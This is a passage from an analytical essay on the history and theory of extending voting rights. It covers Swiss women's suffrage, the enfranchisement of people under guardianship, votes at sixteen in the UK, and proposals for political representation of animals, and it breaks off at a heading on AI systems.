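Despite the defeat, some cantons gave women the vote on their own. Men in Vaud voted to admit women to cantonal elections on the same day that the national proposal failed. Neuchâtel followed later in 1959 and Geneva in 1960. In 1966 Basel-Stadt became the first German-speaking canton to do so, and by the end of 1970 nine cantons and half-cantons had given women the vote. Millions of Swiss people could now see for themselves whether women's voting led to neglected homes or quarrelling couples, as some had predicted.

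Pressure from abroad then gave the government a reason to try again. In 1963 Switzerland had joined the Council of Europe, which promotes democracy and human rights. In 1968 the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a formal exception, called a reservation, because Swiss women could not vote. Women's organisations were furious that the government would rather make an exception to human rights than change the law. On 1 March 1969 several thousand people marched to the parliament building in Bern, and by the end of the year the government had drafted a new proposal.

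The government could have kept its reservation to the Convention instead of acting, but the Convention made the exclusion embarrassing and gave campaigners a simple argument that politicians found hard to answer. All four parties in the government now recommended a yes vote. On 7 February 1971 men approved the change by 621,109 votes to 323,882, or 66 percent to 34, almost exactly reversing the proportions of twelve years earlier. Eight cantons and half-cantons still voted no, all of them in the German-speaking centre and east.

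Party advantage explains little of this. Women were more than half of adults, so a party that expected to gain from their votes would have had a very strong reason to press for reform, and one that expected to lose would have opposed it. But the main parties ended up on the same side. Men also had no reason to fear a revolt.

### Appenzell Innerrhoden and the court

The 1971 vote covered national elections and referendums, and left each canton to decide who could vote in its own. Nearly all had given women the vote by the end of 1972. The last to do so was Appenzell Innerrhoden, a rural half-canton in the east, where men voted by raising their hands at a yearly open-air assembly. About 95 percent of its voters had voted no in 1959, and about 70 percent did so in 1971. The assembly refused women the cantonal vote in 1973, in 1982 and on 29 April 1990.

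A local woman, Theresa Rohner, took the matter to the Federal Supreme Court. In November 1990 the judges ruled unanimously that the canton had to admit women. They relied on an article guaranteeing men and women equal rights, which Swiss voters had added to the national constitution in 1981. They held that the canton's own constitution, which gave the vote to the people of the canton, must be read to include women. Women took part in the assembly for the first time in April 1991.

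Women, who already had the national vote, helped pass the 1981 article that overcame the last local refusal. In Appenzell, as in Wisconsin in 1866, a court ruling secured the vote after voters had rejected it several times, so neither reform depended on persuading the remaining opponents.

### Why direct voting delayed reform

Most western European countries had given women the vote by the early 1950s. France did so in 1944 through a decree of its provisional government, and Belgium's parliament completed the change in 1948. Liechtenstein, which like Switzerland put the question to its male voters, rejected women's suffrage in 1971 and 1973 and accepted it in 1984 with 51 percent in favour. This comparison suggests that referendums among men delayed women's suffrage, but the evidence is weak because France and Belgium, unlike Switzerland, had just been occupied, and Switzerland and Liechtenstein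 are only two small neighbouring countries.

The Swiss Parliament offers a better comparison, since its members and the voters answered the same question. Parliament approved women's suffrage in 1958, and the voters approved it in 1971. Even if some members voted tactically, Switzerland would probably have given women the vote about a decade earlier without a compulsory referendum.

Voters might hold out longer than legislators for several reasons. In the earlier example of the farmers' organisation, 250 voters could change a legislator's position by threatening to withdraw their support. In a referendum no seat is at stake, so the same 250 men can contribute only their own votes. Campaigners for an excluded group usually have a committed minority behind them, so they lose most of their influence when the question goes to the voters.

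A vote was also worth more to Swiss men than to Frenchmen, because they used it to approve or reject laws as well as to choose representatives, often several times a year. Sharing the vote with an equal number of women roughly halved their say over each decision, so C, the cost of diluted power, was higher for them.

Parties can bargain over reform in ways that millions of voters cannot. Some legislators might accept women's suffrage in return for help with another bill, and a government can make its members support a policy they dislike. In a referendum, campaigners have to win over a majority on the merits, and in Switzerland they had to do it again canton by canton.

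Lizzeri and Persico's prediction that reform is easier by referendum does not hold in the northern states and Switzerland, because most existing voters there expected no gain from extending the vote. Extension meant giving something up for the sake of others, and politicians whose party stood to gain from the new voters could be persuaded to support it sooner than the existing voters could.

### How quickly minds changed

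Support for Black suffrage in Iowa rose from 10 to 57 percent in eleven years, and support for women's suffrage in Switzerland rose from 33 to 66 percent in twelve. Changes this large might reflect new voters replacing old ones as well as men changing their minds. Swiss turnout, which fell from 67 percent in 1959 to 58 percent in 1971, gives a rough way to separate the two.

| Of every 100 men with the vote | 1959 | 1971 |
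|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 22 | 38 |
| Voted no | 45 | 20 |
| Did not vote | 33 | 42 |

Suppose a quarter of the men who could vote in 1971 had come of age since 1959. If they turned out at the average rate and four in five voted yes, they supplied about 12 of the 38 yes votes and 3 of the 20 no votes per 100 eligible men. The older three quarters then cast 26 yes votes and 17 no votes. If these older men had voted like the rest of the electorate in 1959, they cast about 17 yes votes and 34 no votes that year. On these assumptions, their no votes fell by about half between the two referendums, because men either changed sides or stayed at home.

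This probably overstates how many men changed their minds, because those who died between the two votes were older and may have been more hostile than the rest. But generational change cannot easily explain the whole result. Many Swiss men seem to have dropped their opposition within twelve years, though some may still not have supported the reform and just no longer cared enough to vote against it.

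Argument alone had not won a majority earlier. American abolitionists had demanded equal voting rights since the 1830s, and Swiss campaigners had made their case for decades before 1959. In both countries, opinion moved quickly after voters had new experience to judge by. In the United States this came from service alongside Black soldiers, and in Switzerland from neighbouring cantons where women already voted. Moral persuasion can therefore win a majority without threats or bargains, but campaigners may wait a generation or more for events that make their argument believable.

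Swiss women were also better able than Black Americans to protect the vote once they had won it. They became a majority of the electorate in 1971, and no party could realistically propose excluding them again. Black Americans were about an eighth of the national population in 1870, and once the Republicans no longer needed them, they depended on the convictions of white voters who lived far from the southern polling stations.

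## Voters with intellectual disabilities and voters aged sixteen

Black men in the South were useful to a party before it stopped defending them, but people with severe intellectual disabilities have never had that leverage. They cannot organise a revolt, they are too few for parties to court, and other voters don't need their support to win public works such as better drains. In much of Europe, adults automatically lost the vote when a court placed them under guardianship, which gives someone else authority over some or all of a person's legal decisions. Since 2010, several countries have ended or limited these bans. Others have lowered the voting age to 16, which admits a larger group with slightly more to offer politicians.

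### A promise made in advance

In December 2006 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which organisations of disabled people had helped to draft. Article 29 requires states to guarantee disabled people political rights on an equal basis with others, including the right to vote, with help from a person of their choice if they ask for it. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on the same terms as everyone else. Neither article makes an exception for intellectual disability.

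Hungary and Spain ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2007, and Germany did so in 2009. Few legislators probably saw ratification as a decision to enlarge the electorate, since voting is one of dozens of subjects the treaty covers. But once a country had ratified it, campaigners only had to persuade parliament that the country should do what it had already promised, rather than that people under guardianship deserved the vote.

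### Alajos Kiss

The first important test was the case of Alajos Kiss, who had manic depression. According to Strasbourg Observers (2010), a blog about the European Court of Human Rights, a Hungarian court placed him under partial guardianship in 2005, and he discovered before the 2006 election that he could not vote. The Hungarian constitution barred everyone under partial or full guardianship from voting.

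The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Alajos Kiss's favour in May 2010. According to Law and Pluralism's summary of *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary*, the judges accepted that a state may want only people who can make informed decisions to take part in public affairs, but objected that Hungary had never checked whether Kiss could do so. They also applied stricter scrutiny than usual because the voting ban affected a group that had long faced discrimination.

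Estimates of how many people Hungary's ban affected differ. *European Court of Human Rights upholds the right to vote*, published by the Mental Disability Advocacy Center, which had long campaigned against such bans, gives 80,000 adults. A later case reproduced by Election Judgments cites an estimate of 0.75 percent of the voting-age population, which would be about 60,000 people.

Hungary's new constitution ended the automatic ban on voting by people under guardianship in 2012, but it required judges to decide case by case whether each person should vote. Only 23 percent of those placed under partial guardianship in 2013 and 2014 kept the right, according to the Council of Europe's *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary*. In 2013 the UN committee that oversees the disability convention objected that testing disabled people individually is still discrimination, because nobody tests other voters. The European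 Court has not gone that far. In *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* it again condemned only removing the vote without an individual assessment.

The two bodies disagree about whether the right to vote depends on ability. The committee holds that being an adult citizen is enough, while the Court lets a state exclude a citizen if a judge has assessed that person and found them unable to make a political choice.

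### Spain's unanimous vote

Spain adopted the committee's view. Its law of December 2018, *Ley Orgánica 2/2018* (BOE, 2018), repealed the provisions that took the vote from people whom a court had declared legally incapable and from some patients in psychiatric hospitals. The text opens with the state's guarantee of equal treatment for all citizens. *La tramitación parlamentaria de la reforma del sufragio* (Fernández Esquer, 2019) traces the bill from its beginnings in the regional parliament of Madrid and reports that 100,000 people regained the vote. Both houses of the national parliament passed the bill unanimously, after a long campaign by disability organisations in which parents played a large part.

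When Spanish judges were placing María del Mar Caamaño Valle's daughter under guardianship, Caamaño Valle asked them to let her daughter keep the vote. They refused because they thought the young woman knew little about politics and was easily influenced. Spain's higher courts upheld the decision. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Caamaño Valle, because the judges had assessed her daughter individually, but by then the Spanish parliament had given her daughter the vote.

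This outcome supports part of a criticism that Gálvez Muñoz made in *Una visión crítica de la Ley Orgánica 2/2018* (2020). He calls it a fallacy that international law or the Spanish constitution obliged parliament to act, and he defends the old rule as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. The European Court's reading of the law left Spain free to keep individual exclusions, though the UN committee's did not. If the reform was optional, the unanimous vote is stronger evidence that legislators believed in it.

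Their one worry was that relatives or carers would cast the new voters' ballots for them. The law therefore includes a sentence, quoted in *Análisis e impacto de la reforma del artículo 3.1*, that lets every person vote "consciously, freely and voluntarily", by any means of communication and with whatever support they need. Before the April 2019 election, the electoral authorities told polling officials that they could record doubts about whether a voter was acting freely but could not turn the voter away.

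### Germany's courts and opposition parties

In Germany, the courts acted before parliament did. Eight people barred by law from voting in the 2013 federal election complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. Some were under guardianship in all matters, and others were offenders whom courts had sent to psychiatric hospitals because they were not criminally responsible. On 29 January 2019, the court upheld all but one of the complaints, finding a breach of the constitutional guarantee of universal elections and of the ban on disadvantaging people because of disability (Federal Constitutional Court, 2019).

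Under the rule, a person lost the vote only if a court had appointed a full guardian. Someone with the same disability could vote if their family managed without a guardian, or if they had signed a power of attorney in time. The judges held that whether a court had appointed a guardian was a matter of chance and could not justify the difference in voting rights. They accepted that a legislature may still exclude a group that cannot take part in political communication between the people and the government, provided that it identifies the group accurately.

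DW's *Germany* (2019) reports that 82,220 people were affected, while Social Platform's *Inclusion Europe* (2019) reports more than 85,000. The larger figure may include the offenders.

Inclusion Europe's *Decision of the German Constitutional Court* (2019) credits the case to Lebenshilfe and eight other German organisations. Parents and professionals had founded Lebenshilfe in 1958 to support children with intellectual disabilities, and its chair in 2019, Ulla Schmidt, was a Social Democratic member of parliament. Professional guardians also wanted the change, and in BdB's *Ausschluss Behinderter von Wahlen ist verfassungswidrig* (2019), their association's director wondered why politicians had not acted years earlier.

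The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had promised to end the exclusion when they formed their coalition in 2018. GLOBALCIT's *Germany’s Constitutional Court accelerates the enfranchisement of mentally impaired citizens* reports that after the ruling, parliament argued only about whether the new voters should take part in the European election of 26 May 2019. The coalition wanted to wait. Members of three opposition parties, the Free Democrats, the Greens and the Left, applied to the court for an urgent order, which it granted in April.

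Party advantage is an unlikely motive here, since the three opposition parties disagree about most things and could not all have expected to gain from the same 82,000 people. But the coalition's delay shows how little pressure there was to act, even on a reform that nearly everyone supported and that cost almost nothing.

### Austria and Scotland lower the age

Sixteen-year-olds differ from people with intellectual disabilities in that they will all have the vote within two years anyway, and there are enough of them for parties to take an interest.

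Austria lowered the voting age for national elections from 18 to 16 in 2007. The Social Democrats wanted the change, and their coalition partner, the conservative People's Party, accepted it as part of a package that also introduced postal voting, which the conservatives wanted. Voters in a referendum cannot bargain in this way. If the Social Democrats hoped the change would win them votes, the first election under the new rule, in 2008, was discouraging. Exit polls put the far-right Freedom Party first among voters under thirty. But that group was much larger than the newly enfranchised 16- and 17-year-olds, and the Freedom Party would have done well among the rest without the reform.

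*Voting Age Reform, Political Partisanship and Multi-Level Governance in the UK* (Tonge, Loughran and Mycock, 2021) describes how Scotland began lowering the voting age to sixteen with the independence referendum of 2014. The Scottish National Party government, which wanted independence, had some reason to expect young people to be sympathetic. But in 2015 the Scottish Parliament unanimously lowered the age for its own elections, with the support of Conservatives who had opposed the change before the referendum. They had seen the new voters take part without obvious harm, as Swiss men had seen women do in neighbouring cantons. Wales later lowered its voting age too.

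### The United Kingdom's bill

The Labour Party promised votes at 16 for the whole country before it won the 2024 election, and its Representation of the People Bill would add about 1.7 million people to the electorate. According to Cambridge Town Owl's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), the House of Commons voted 410 to 105 on 2 March 2026 to defeat a Conservative motion to refuse the bill a second reading, the stage at which MPs consider a bill's general principle. The bill then passed that stage without a vote.

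TheyWorkForYou's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), which counts three fewer votes against the motion, shows that every Labour, Liberal Democrat, Scottish National, Green and Plaid Cymru member who took part opposed it and every Conservative and Reform UK member supported it. The motion also included complaints about automatic voter registration and foreign interference in politics, so a vote for it was not purely a vote against enfranchising sixteen-year-olds.

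The Commons finished with the bill in September. In late November it was still at committee stage in the House of Lords, and UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) lists sittings until 14 December. The voting age for elections to the Commons is still 18. The Conservative peer Lord Udny-Lister proposed amendments to keep it at 18 or to hold a referendum within two years of the Act. His party's spokeswoman said that the Conservatives would not oppose the lower age, because it had been in the governing party's manifesto.

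A referendum might well stop votes at sixteen. *Public opinion, political partisanship and the Votes-at-16 debate in the United Kingdom* (Loughran, Mycock and Tonge, 2022) finds that politicians have made most of the demands for a lower voting age, while the public has tended to oppose it for Westminster elections. The former Labour minister Lord Murphy answered that a manifesto commitment is the same as a referendum. That claims too much, because Labour won about a third of the vote in 2024 and its supporters were choosing a whole programme.

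### Is it party advantage?

Lord Udny-Lister accused the government of "gerrymandering the franchise", in the debate that Llewelyn, in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*, reports. The size of the possible gain is easy to estimate. If the newcomers are a share s of the enlarged electorate, and a party has the support of p_new of them and p_old of existing voters, its national share changes by

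s(p_new − p_old)

The United Kingdom has about 48 million registered voters, so adding 1.7 million people aged 16 and 17 would make them 3.4 percent of the total. In July 2025, Focaldata's *Westminster voting intention* (2025) put Labour at 35 percent in this age group and 23 percent overall. If the new voters were as likely to vote as everyone else, Labour would gain about 0.4 points (0.034 × 12). Focaldata calculated that Labour and the Greens would each gain 0.3 points and the other main parties would each lose 0.2.

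The change adds an average of about 2,600 people to each of the 650 constituencies. If half of them voted and Labour led Reform UK by 18 points among them, as in that poll, Labour would gain about 235 votes on Reform UK in a typical seat, enough to decide only the closest contests.

The formula also explains why Reform opposes the change. Reform came second among this age group, with 20 percent, in the poll for ITV News' *Votes at 16* (2025). But a party gains only if it is more popular with new voters than with existing ones, and Reform is no more popular with this age group than with existing voters.

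All these figures are uncertain. English notes in *Reform and young people in the context of votes at 16* that pollsters cannot check a sample of teenagers against how they voted last time. In a poll of new young voters reported in the University of Glasgow's *New youth voters feel 'overwhelmingly unprepared' for voting*, 31 percent did not know whom to support. Opinion also changes, and Ipsos' *18-34s analysis* (2026) found the Greens at 34 percent among adults under 35 in spring 2026, with Labour at 22 percent, only two points above its share among all adults. If people under 18 have moved in the same direction, Labour has continued with a reform that mainly helps a rival.

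The minister in charge, Baroness Taylor, told her critics that they could not both accuse Labour of rigging the electorate and warn that smaller parties would benefit. The two criticisms are compatible, because a party may expect an advantage and be wrong, as the Conservatives found in 1868. Still, the Liberal Democrats backed the reform even though Focaldata found they would lose slightly from it, which is a small piece of evidence that they acted on principle.

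The best evidence that party interest plays a part in the dispute over votes at 16 comes from 1969, when Parliament lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 with little controversy. Loughran and colleagues trace the present division to the importance of age in how people now vote, with younger Labour supporters most in favour and older Conservatives most opposed. The case in principle for a lower voting age was as strong in 1969 as it is today, so it does not explain why the parties have since divided. Party interest probably explains who supports votes at 16 better than it explains why anyone first proposed it.

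### Why the disability reforms met less resistance

Germany's and Spain's reforms were small even beside the British one.

| Reform | People admitted | Share of existing electorate | Opposition in parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | about 82,000 | 0.1% | Over the starting date |
| Spain, 2018 | about 100,000 | 0.3% | None in the final votes |
| United Kingdom, votes at 16 | about 1.7 million | 3.5% | Divided by party |

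For people under guardianship, the inequality for comparing cases comes down to aB > C. The cost, C, had been tiny for decades, but the exclusions stayed. Many legislators presumably thought the vote was worth nothing to people who could not use it, and others had no reason to spend parliamentary time on the question, so someone had to force them to consider it.

Relatives and disability organisations did much of that work. They had votes, money and contacts in parliament, but they could not protect a disabled son's right to vote by private arrangement, as Victorian fathers had protected their daughters' property through marriage settlements. In Germany, though, a family could unknowingly preserve that right by never asking for a guardian.

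The campaigners could also appeal to a principle their opponents already accepted. Victorian radicals had to persuade Parliament that poor men were entitled to a vote at all. By 2018 nobody in the Spanish parliament disputed that adult citizens should have one, so those who wanted to exclude some had to justify the exception. Sixteen-year-olds cannot rely on this principle, because it applies to adults and the dispute is about who counts as one. The Conservative peer Baroness Coffey has proposed an amendment substituting 17 to make ministers explain why they chose 16, which resembles the Victorian question about £7 and £6. In ITV's poll, about half of 16- and 17-year-olds themselves opposed lowering the voting age.

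### Which conditions could hold for non-humans

A small number of new votes is the easiest condition to reproduce, but not by giving each being a vote, because there are far more farmed animals than people and a developer can copy an AI system as often as it likes. Parliament could fix the number of votes or seats for their proxies. One proxy vote for every thousand human votes would dilute existing voters' power by about as much as the German reform did. Parliament would then decide how much influence the proxies had, regardless of how many beings they represented, and incumbents would be tempted to keep that influence small.

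Some non-humans have allies among voters, since many people love their pets and some are attached to AI systems they talk to every day. But affection for pets does little to help farmed animals. Parents of disabled children formed organisations that also worked for other people's children, because the same law excluded all the children. Pet owners have no comparable reason to campaign for farmed animals.

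The principle of equal citizenship does not cover non-humans. Nobody in Spain or Germany had to show that people under guardianship were members of the political community, and Kiss and the German complainants could go to court because judges already recognised their rights. Advocates for animals or AI systems would first have to establish membership, and even then the German judges' remark about political communication would count against animals.

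The people who regained the vote also cast their own ballots, with help if they need it. A carer who marks the ballot as the voter wishes gains no power, but a proxy for a cow would have to decide what the cow wants, and so would gain a second vote. Spanish legislators' fear about carers would apply to every proxy vote cast for an animal.

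## Animals, who can neither revolt nor vote

A few proxy votes for animals would take very little power from existing voters, but those voters would still need a reason to create them. Most of the reasons electorates had for extending the vote to excluded people do not apply to animals.

### Threats, votes and shared interests

Animals kill people and ruin crops, but they cannot offer to stop in return for a concession. People who fear them put up fences rather than make concessions, so R, the harm from revolt that extension avoids, is zero.

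The electoral gain, E, depends on who would cast the animals' votes. Parties would court the proxies, and a farmer would want different promises from a charity worker. A government that could choose the proxies would be tempted to choose its own supporters, and its opponents would accuse it of rigging the electorate, as some Conservatives have done over votes at sixteen. Parties might therefore introduce proxy votes for their own advantage without benefiting animals.

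People and animals share some interests, such as controlling rabies and bird flu. But existing voters can already elect a government that vaccinates, and when bird flu reaches a farm, officials protect everyone else by killing the flock. New voters could make favours too expensive in towns that feared cholera, but giving animals votes would not if existing voters cast them as proxies. In the drains example, a party could buy 33 of the 50 voters with £100. If each of the 50 also cast a vote for an animal, the same £100 would still buy 33 people, who would now cast 66 of the 100 votes. Favours would still beat drains, so G is zero too.

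That leaves aB, the weight incumbents give to the animals' benefit, to outweigh the cost.

### How much concern it would take

In the revolution example from 1832, democracy lowers each rich person's income from 9 to 6.6 and, for each rich person, raises three poor people's incomes from 1 to 1.8. Suppose that nobody expects a revolt, and that the rich decide as a group, counting one another's losses in full and a poor stranger's gain at weight a. Each rich person loses 2.4, and the three poor people gain 0.8 each, which also adds up to 2.4. If income is worth the same to everyone, the rich favour democracy only if they count a stranger's gain as much as their own.

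In the earlier £10 example, a weight of a thousandth was enough only because the incumbent ignored other incumbents' losses. If she had counted them too, she would also have needed a weight of 1.

Most people would say that 0.8 matters more to someone who has 1 than to someone who has 9. Economists often express this by measuring satisfaction as the logarithm of income, which makes the same percentage change matter equally at every level. A rich person then loses ln 9 − ln 6.6, or 0.31, and each poor person gains ln 1.8, or 0.59. The rich favour democracy if

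3 × 0.59 × a > 0.31

so a weight of about 0.18 is enough.

The same calculation applies to animals. If N animals each gain g for every voter who loses c, the weight voters give to the animals' gains must exceed c/(N × g). People kill roughly ten land animals per person for food each year. With ten animals to each voter, and each animal gaining half of what the voter loses, any weight above 0.2 would be enough. Large numbers therefore make up for much indifference, provided voters accept that an animal's gain can be compared with their own loss at all.

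### Altruists who keep their power

There is a difficulty with this argument. Rich people who care about the poor do not have to give them the vote, because they can simply tax themselves. At a tax rate t, a poor person in the example has 1 + 2t and a rich person has 9 − 6t. If the rich measure satisfaction by logarithms, they do best by choosing

t = (9a − 1)/(6a + 2)

up to the ceiling of 40 percent.

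| Weight on a poor stranger | Tax the rich choose if they keep power | Tax under democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 40% |

At a weight of 0.2, the rich would prefer democracy to staying in charge and paying nothing, but they would rather stay in charge and pay 25 percent. From about 0.27 upwards, they would choose the same tax as a poor majority. They don't gain by giving up power at any weight. Concern for others can explain transfers to the poor, and likewise laws that protect animals, but it doesn't yet explain votes for either.

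Voters can also use their own votes to help animals. The Dutch Party for the Animals, founded in 2002, won two of the 150 seats in the lower house in 2006 with nearly 2 percent of the vote. Like the farmers' organisation that wanted votes for women, such a bloc gives other politicians an electoral reason to help. Its supporters will most likely ask for better laws, since these help animals directly.

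The calculation changes if today's altruists do not trust their successors to keep helping the poor. Suppose the rich give the poor a weight of 0.2. Compared with paying nothing, a year of taxing themselves at 25 percent is worth 0.061 to them, in the same logarithmic units, and a year of democracy is worth 0.043. If their children will stop paying, the gain from the tax ends then. Democracy is the better choice if they expect concern for the poor to last through less than about 70 percent of the future, with later years counting for less.

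Altruists face the same commitment problem, except that they worry their own side may break its promise. Representation for animals adds to protective laws if it makes those laws harder to repeal or easier to enforce. B should include only that added benefit, which is much smaller than the total benefit of good laws to animals.

### Britain's cattle act of 1822

In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to beat or ill-treat cattle, horses, sheep and donkeys wantonly and cruelly, with a fine of up to £5. Richard Martin, the member for Galway, proposed the bill, and members chosen by a tiny electorate passed it, though the animals could do nothing for them in return. In the same session the Commons rejected Lord John Russell's motion for parliamentary reform by 269 votes to 164, so Parliament protected animals while still refusing to share power with most of its own people.

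Supporters of the 1822 Act gave up little by passing it. Drovers and carters, few of whom could vote, were the people most likely to break it, and owners had their own reasons to want hired men to treat valuable animals well. Parliament had rejected bills against bull-baiting in 1800 and 1802, when William Windham asked why it should ban poor men's sports while gentlemen kept hunting. The 1822 Act did not restrict hunting, and the courts decided that it did not cover bulls either, so bull-baiting remained legal until 1835. The Act is good evidence that members gave animals some weight, though perhaps not much.

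Enforcement was a separate problem, because England did not yet have professional police forces. Martin took offenders to court himself. In 1824 he helped to found the society that became the RSPCA, which paid inspectors to do the same. Private people in effect spoke for animals before magistrates, but this role gave them no say over the law itself. In *Where politics fails*, on the RSPCA's website, the Canadian writer Sue Donaldson still describes animals as an afterthought in politics and wants their interests represented in political institutions.

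### Germany's constitutional clause of 2002

Since 1994, Article 20a of the German constitution had required the state to protect the natural foundations of life. In May 2002 the Bundestag voted 543 to 19 to add the words "and the animals", and the upper house agreed. Earlier attempts had failed because the Christian Democrats withheld the votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

Sympathy for animals was probably not the only reason they changed their minds. In January 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court had upheld a Muslim butcher's claim to an exemption from the ban on slaughter without stunning. Many voters disliked the ruling, and a general election was due in September. Some support for the clause may have come from hostility to a religious minority.

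Whatever the motives, the clause is the kind of commitment a doubtful altruist would want. Before 2002, an ordinary law protecting animals was weak against a constitutional freedom such as research or religion. Judges now have to weigh the two, and a later parliament needs two thirds of both houses to remove the clause. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court relied on the clause when it ruled that the economic advantage of high-yielding laying hens did not by itself justify killing their male chicks. Parliament banned the practice from 2022.

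German legislators therefore bound their successors with a constitutional clause, without giving anyone a vote on animals' behalf. This weakens the case for representation unless representatives could do something the clause does not. Most obviously, they could challenge officials who ignore the clause, since animals cannot. In 2019 the campaign group PETA brought a constitutional complaint in the name of piglets castrated without anaesthetic, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear it.

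Some German states let recognised animal protection organisations sue on animals' behalf. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous, passed such a law in 2013, but a new government let it expire at the end of 2018. The constitutional clause remained in force, but organisations there could no longer go to court over it.

Swiss voters faced a similar choice in March 2010, in a national referendum on whether every canton should pay a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases, as Zurich had done since the early 1990s. About 70 percent voted no, and Zurich's own post ended soon afterwards. Opponents argued that Switzerland's animal welfare laws, already among the strictest in Europe, were enough. The lawyers would have had no power over legislation, so they would barely have diluted the voters' own power. Many voters evidently saw little extra benefit in representation, as the argument about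 altruists would predict.

### Proposals for giving animals a voice

The least demanding proposal would not change who can vote. In teaching notes written for Lancaster University in 2005, the philosopher John O'Neill quotes a 1996 argument by the political theorist Robert Goodin that only people can vote. Goodin hoped that enough people with enough influence would come to treat nature's interests as their own. Existing voters would give up nothing, but animals would have no protection if those influential people stopped caring about them.

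In his later paper *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, which is about foreigners, Goodin is pessimistic about extending the vote further, concluding that "people insistently want to keep the electorate just as it is". He recalls the hope, expressed before 1832 in the newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian*, that middle-class men who gained the vote would help workers to gain it too. Most of those men lost interest in reform once they could vote.

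The political theorist Robert Garner objects to making animals' protection depend on what humans happen to want. In *Animals and democratic theory* (2017), he starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that those affected by a collective decision should have a say in it. He argues that because laws on farming and land affect animals, their representatives have a democratic right to take part. The philosopher Magaña, who defends a version of this argument, points out that the principle need not mean votes, since an institution that represents the interests of those affected can satisfy some forms of it. One model is a delegate who may speak in a legislature but not vote. A critic of stronger versions of the principle has considered this arrangement for foreigners.

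Speakers without votes would have to rely on persuasion. Garner (2020), in *Can Democracy Ever Favour Animal Advocacy?*, is optimistic about this, provided that politics becomes more deliberative, with citizens reasoning together and sometimes changing their preferences, and with less influence for businesses that profit from animals. A fair debate may help, but John Stuart Mill had a fair hearing in 1867, and most of the members who heard him voted against him.

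The legal scholar Janneke Vink proposes a right to consideration in *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* (Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon, 2021). She distinguishes the people who control a government from the larger group subject to its decisions, which includes young children and, in her view, many animals. She argues that a democracy is legitimate only if it considers the interests of everyone in the larger group. Her proposal is closer to the German clause than to a vote, but it would be stronger than the clause because governments would have to consider animals' interests whatever most voters thought.

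Andrew Dobson, by contrast, would put extra members in parliament. Saward (2006) writes in *Representation* that, under this scheme, special proxies would speak for animals and decide how much each kind should count. According to O'Neill's notes, the proxies would come from the environmental lobby. Of these proposals, Dobson's comes closest to extending the franchise and most clearly dilutes existing voters' power.

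Donaldson and Kymlicka, in *Political Animals*, reject the assumption that animals have no politics of their own. They describe a troop of olive baboons in which tuberculosis killed the dominant males. The survivors became more tolerant, and young males who joined later learned the gentler habits, which lasted after all the original survivors had died. Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka propose different arrangements for three groups of animals:

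- Wild animals in remote places would govern themselves on land from which humans withdrew their claims. Robert Goodin, Carole Pateman and Roy Pateman had discussed sovereignty for great apes in *Simian Sovereignty* (1997).
- Animals such as rats and raccoons, which live near people but not with them, would share the government of a place, much as separate communities share a forest or grazing land.
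- Domesticated animals would be fellow citizens, taking part in local decisions through what they do.

Their model for domesticated animals is the farm sanctuary, where keepers watch how rescued animals use the space and respond by digging a larger pond or planting more trees. Some people who accept animals as citizens do not consider this politics. *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals* argues that domesticated animals are citizens but not responsible political agents.

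These arrangements would give animals much more than a clause or a speaker would. They would also take land and livelihoods from voters, so an electorate would have to give animals' interests far more weight than any has so far. Sanctuaries work because the people who live there have already agreed to put the animals first.

### Proxies who serve themselves

Claims to rule on behalf of others have a bad history. O'Neill notes that people used them to justify husbands speaking for wives and masters for servants, and that Whigs used "virtual representation" to oppose extending the vote. Donaldson makes the same objection to Vink's proposal.

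O'Neill replies that wives and servants could speak for themselves, whereas animals cannot address a parliament. Speaking for animals therefore need not insult them, just as adults do not insult infants by speaking for them. But representatives may still put their own interests first. Edmund Burke, who defended virtual representation, thought it required representatives to share the interests of those they spoke for, and he denied that Irish Catholics had such representatives. Very few humans could meet that condition for pigs, because very few share their interest in higher pork prices.

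Requiring proxies to give their reasons in public, where selfish reasons sound bad, would be a weak safeguard. A proxy with friends in the meat industry could still oppose a welfare law by citing a respectable reason, such as poor families' food bills.

Even an honest proxy has to decide what animals want. Michael Saward argues that representatives always construct a picture of the group they represent, and he criticises Goodin for writing as if nature's interests were self-evident. A proxy for deer might support a cull because a smaller herd is healthier, or oppose killing any deer. The choice can also hurt people. O'Neill reports that at Nagarhole National Park in India, the forest department took steps to remove 6,000 tribal people on the grounds that they competed with tigers for game.

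Animals' behaviour provides some check on a proxy's decisions. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals advised against thin hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages and preferred a heavier mesh. When Hughes and Black let hens choose between floors in 1973, the hens preferred the thin wire. A proxy could be required to justify decisions against such evidence, which no Victorian husband had to do for his wife. But experiments on floors will not settle whether a country should import cheaper eggs. Magaña calls it an open empirical question whether any arrangement for representing animals can be effective.

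### Taking back what was granted

Humans could repeal anything they gave animals. *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* argues that ascribing rights to animals is not enough. In republican political thought, a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind. By this standard, the act of 1822 left cattle as unfree as before, and proxies whom a majority could abolish would not free them either. Black men in the American South lost the vote even though they could organise, sue and protest, which animals cannot do.

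The best reply is that repeal can be made harder, though not impossible. Proxies would fight to keep the arrangement because their seats depended on it. Zurich's lawyer and North Rhine-Westphalia's charities had no votes in the bodies that ended their powers. If proxies held one seat in ten in a parliament that needed a two-thirds majority to abolish them, their opponents would have to win 74 percent of the other members instead of 67.

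If proxies held one seat in a thousand, the figure would hardly move from 67. Incumbents are most likely to accept proxies when there are very few, but so few proxies could do almost nothing to stop a later parliament from removing them.

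## AI systems, and whether they can threaten or vote

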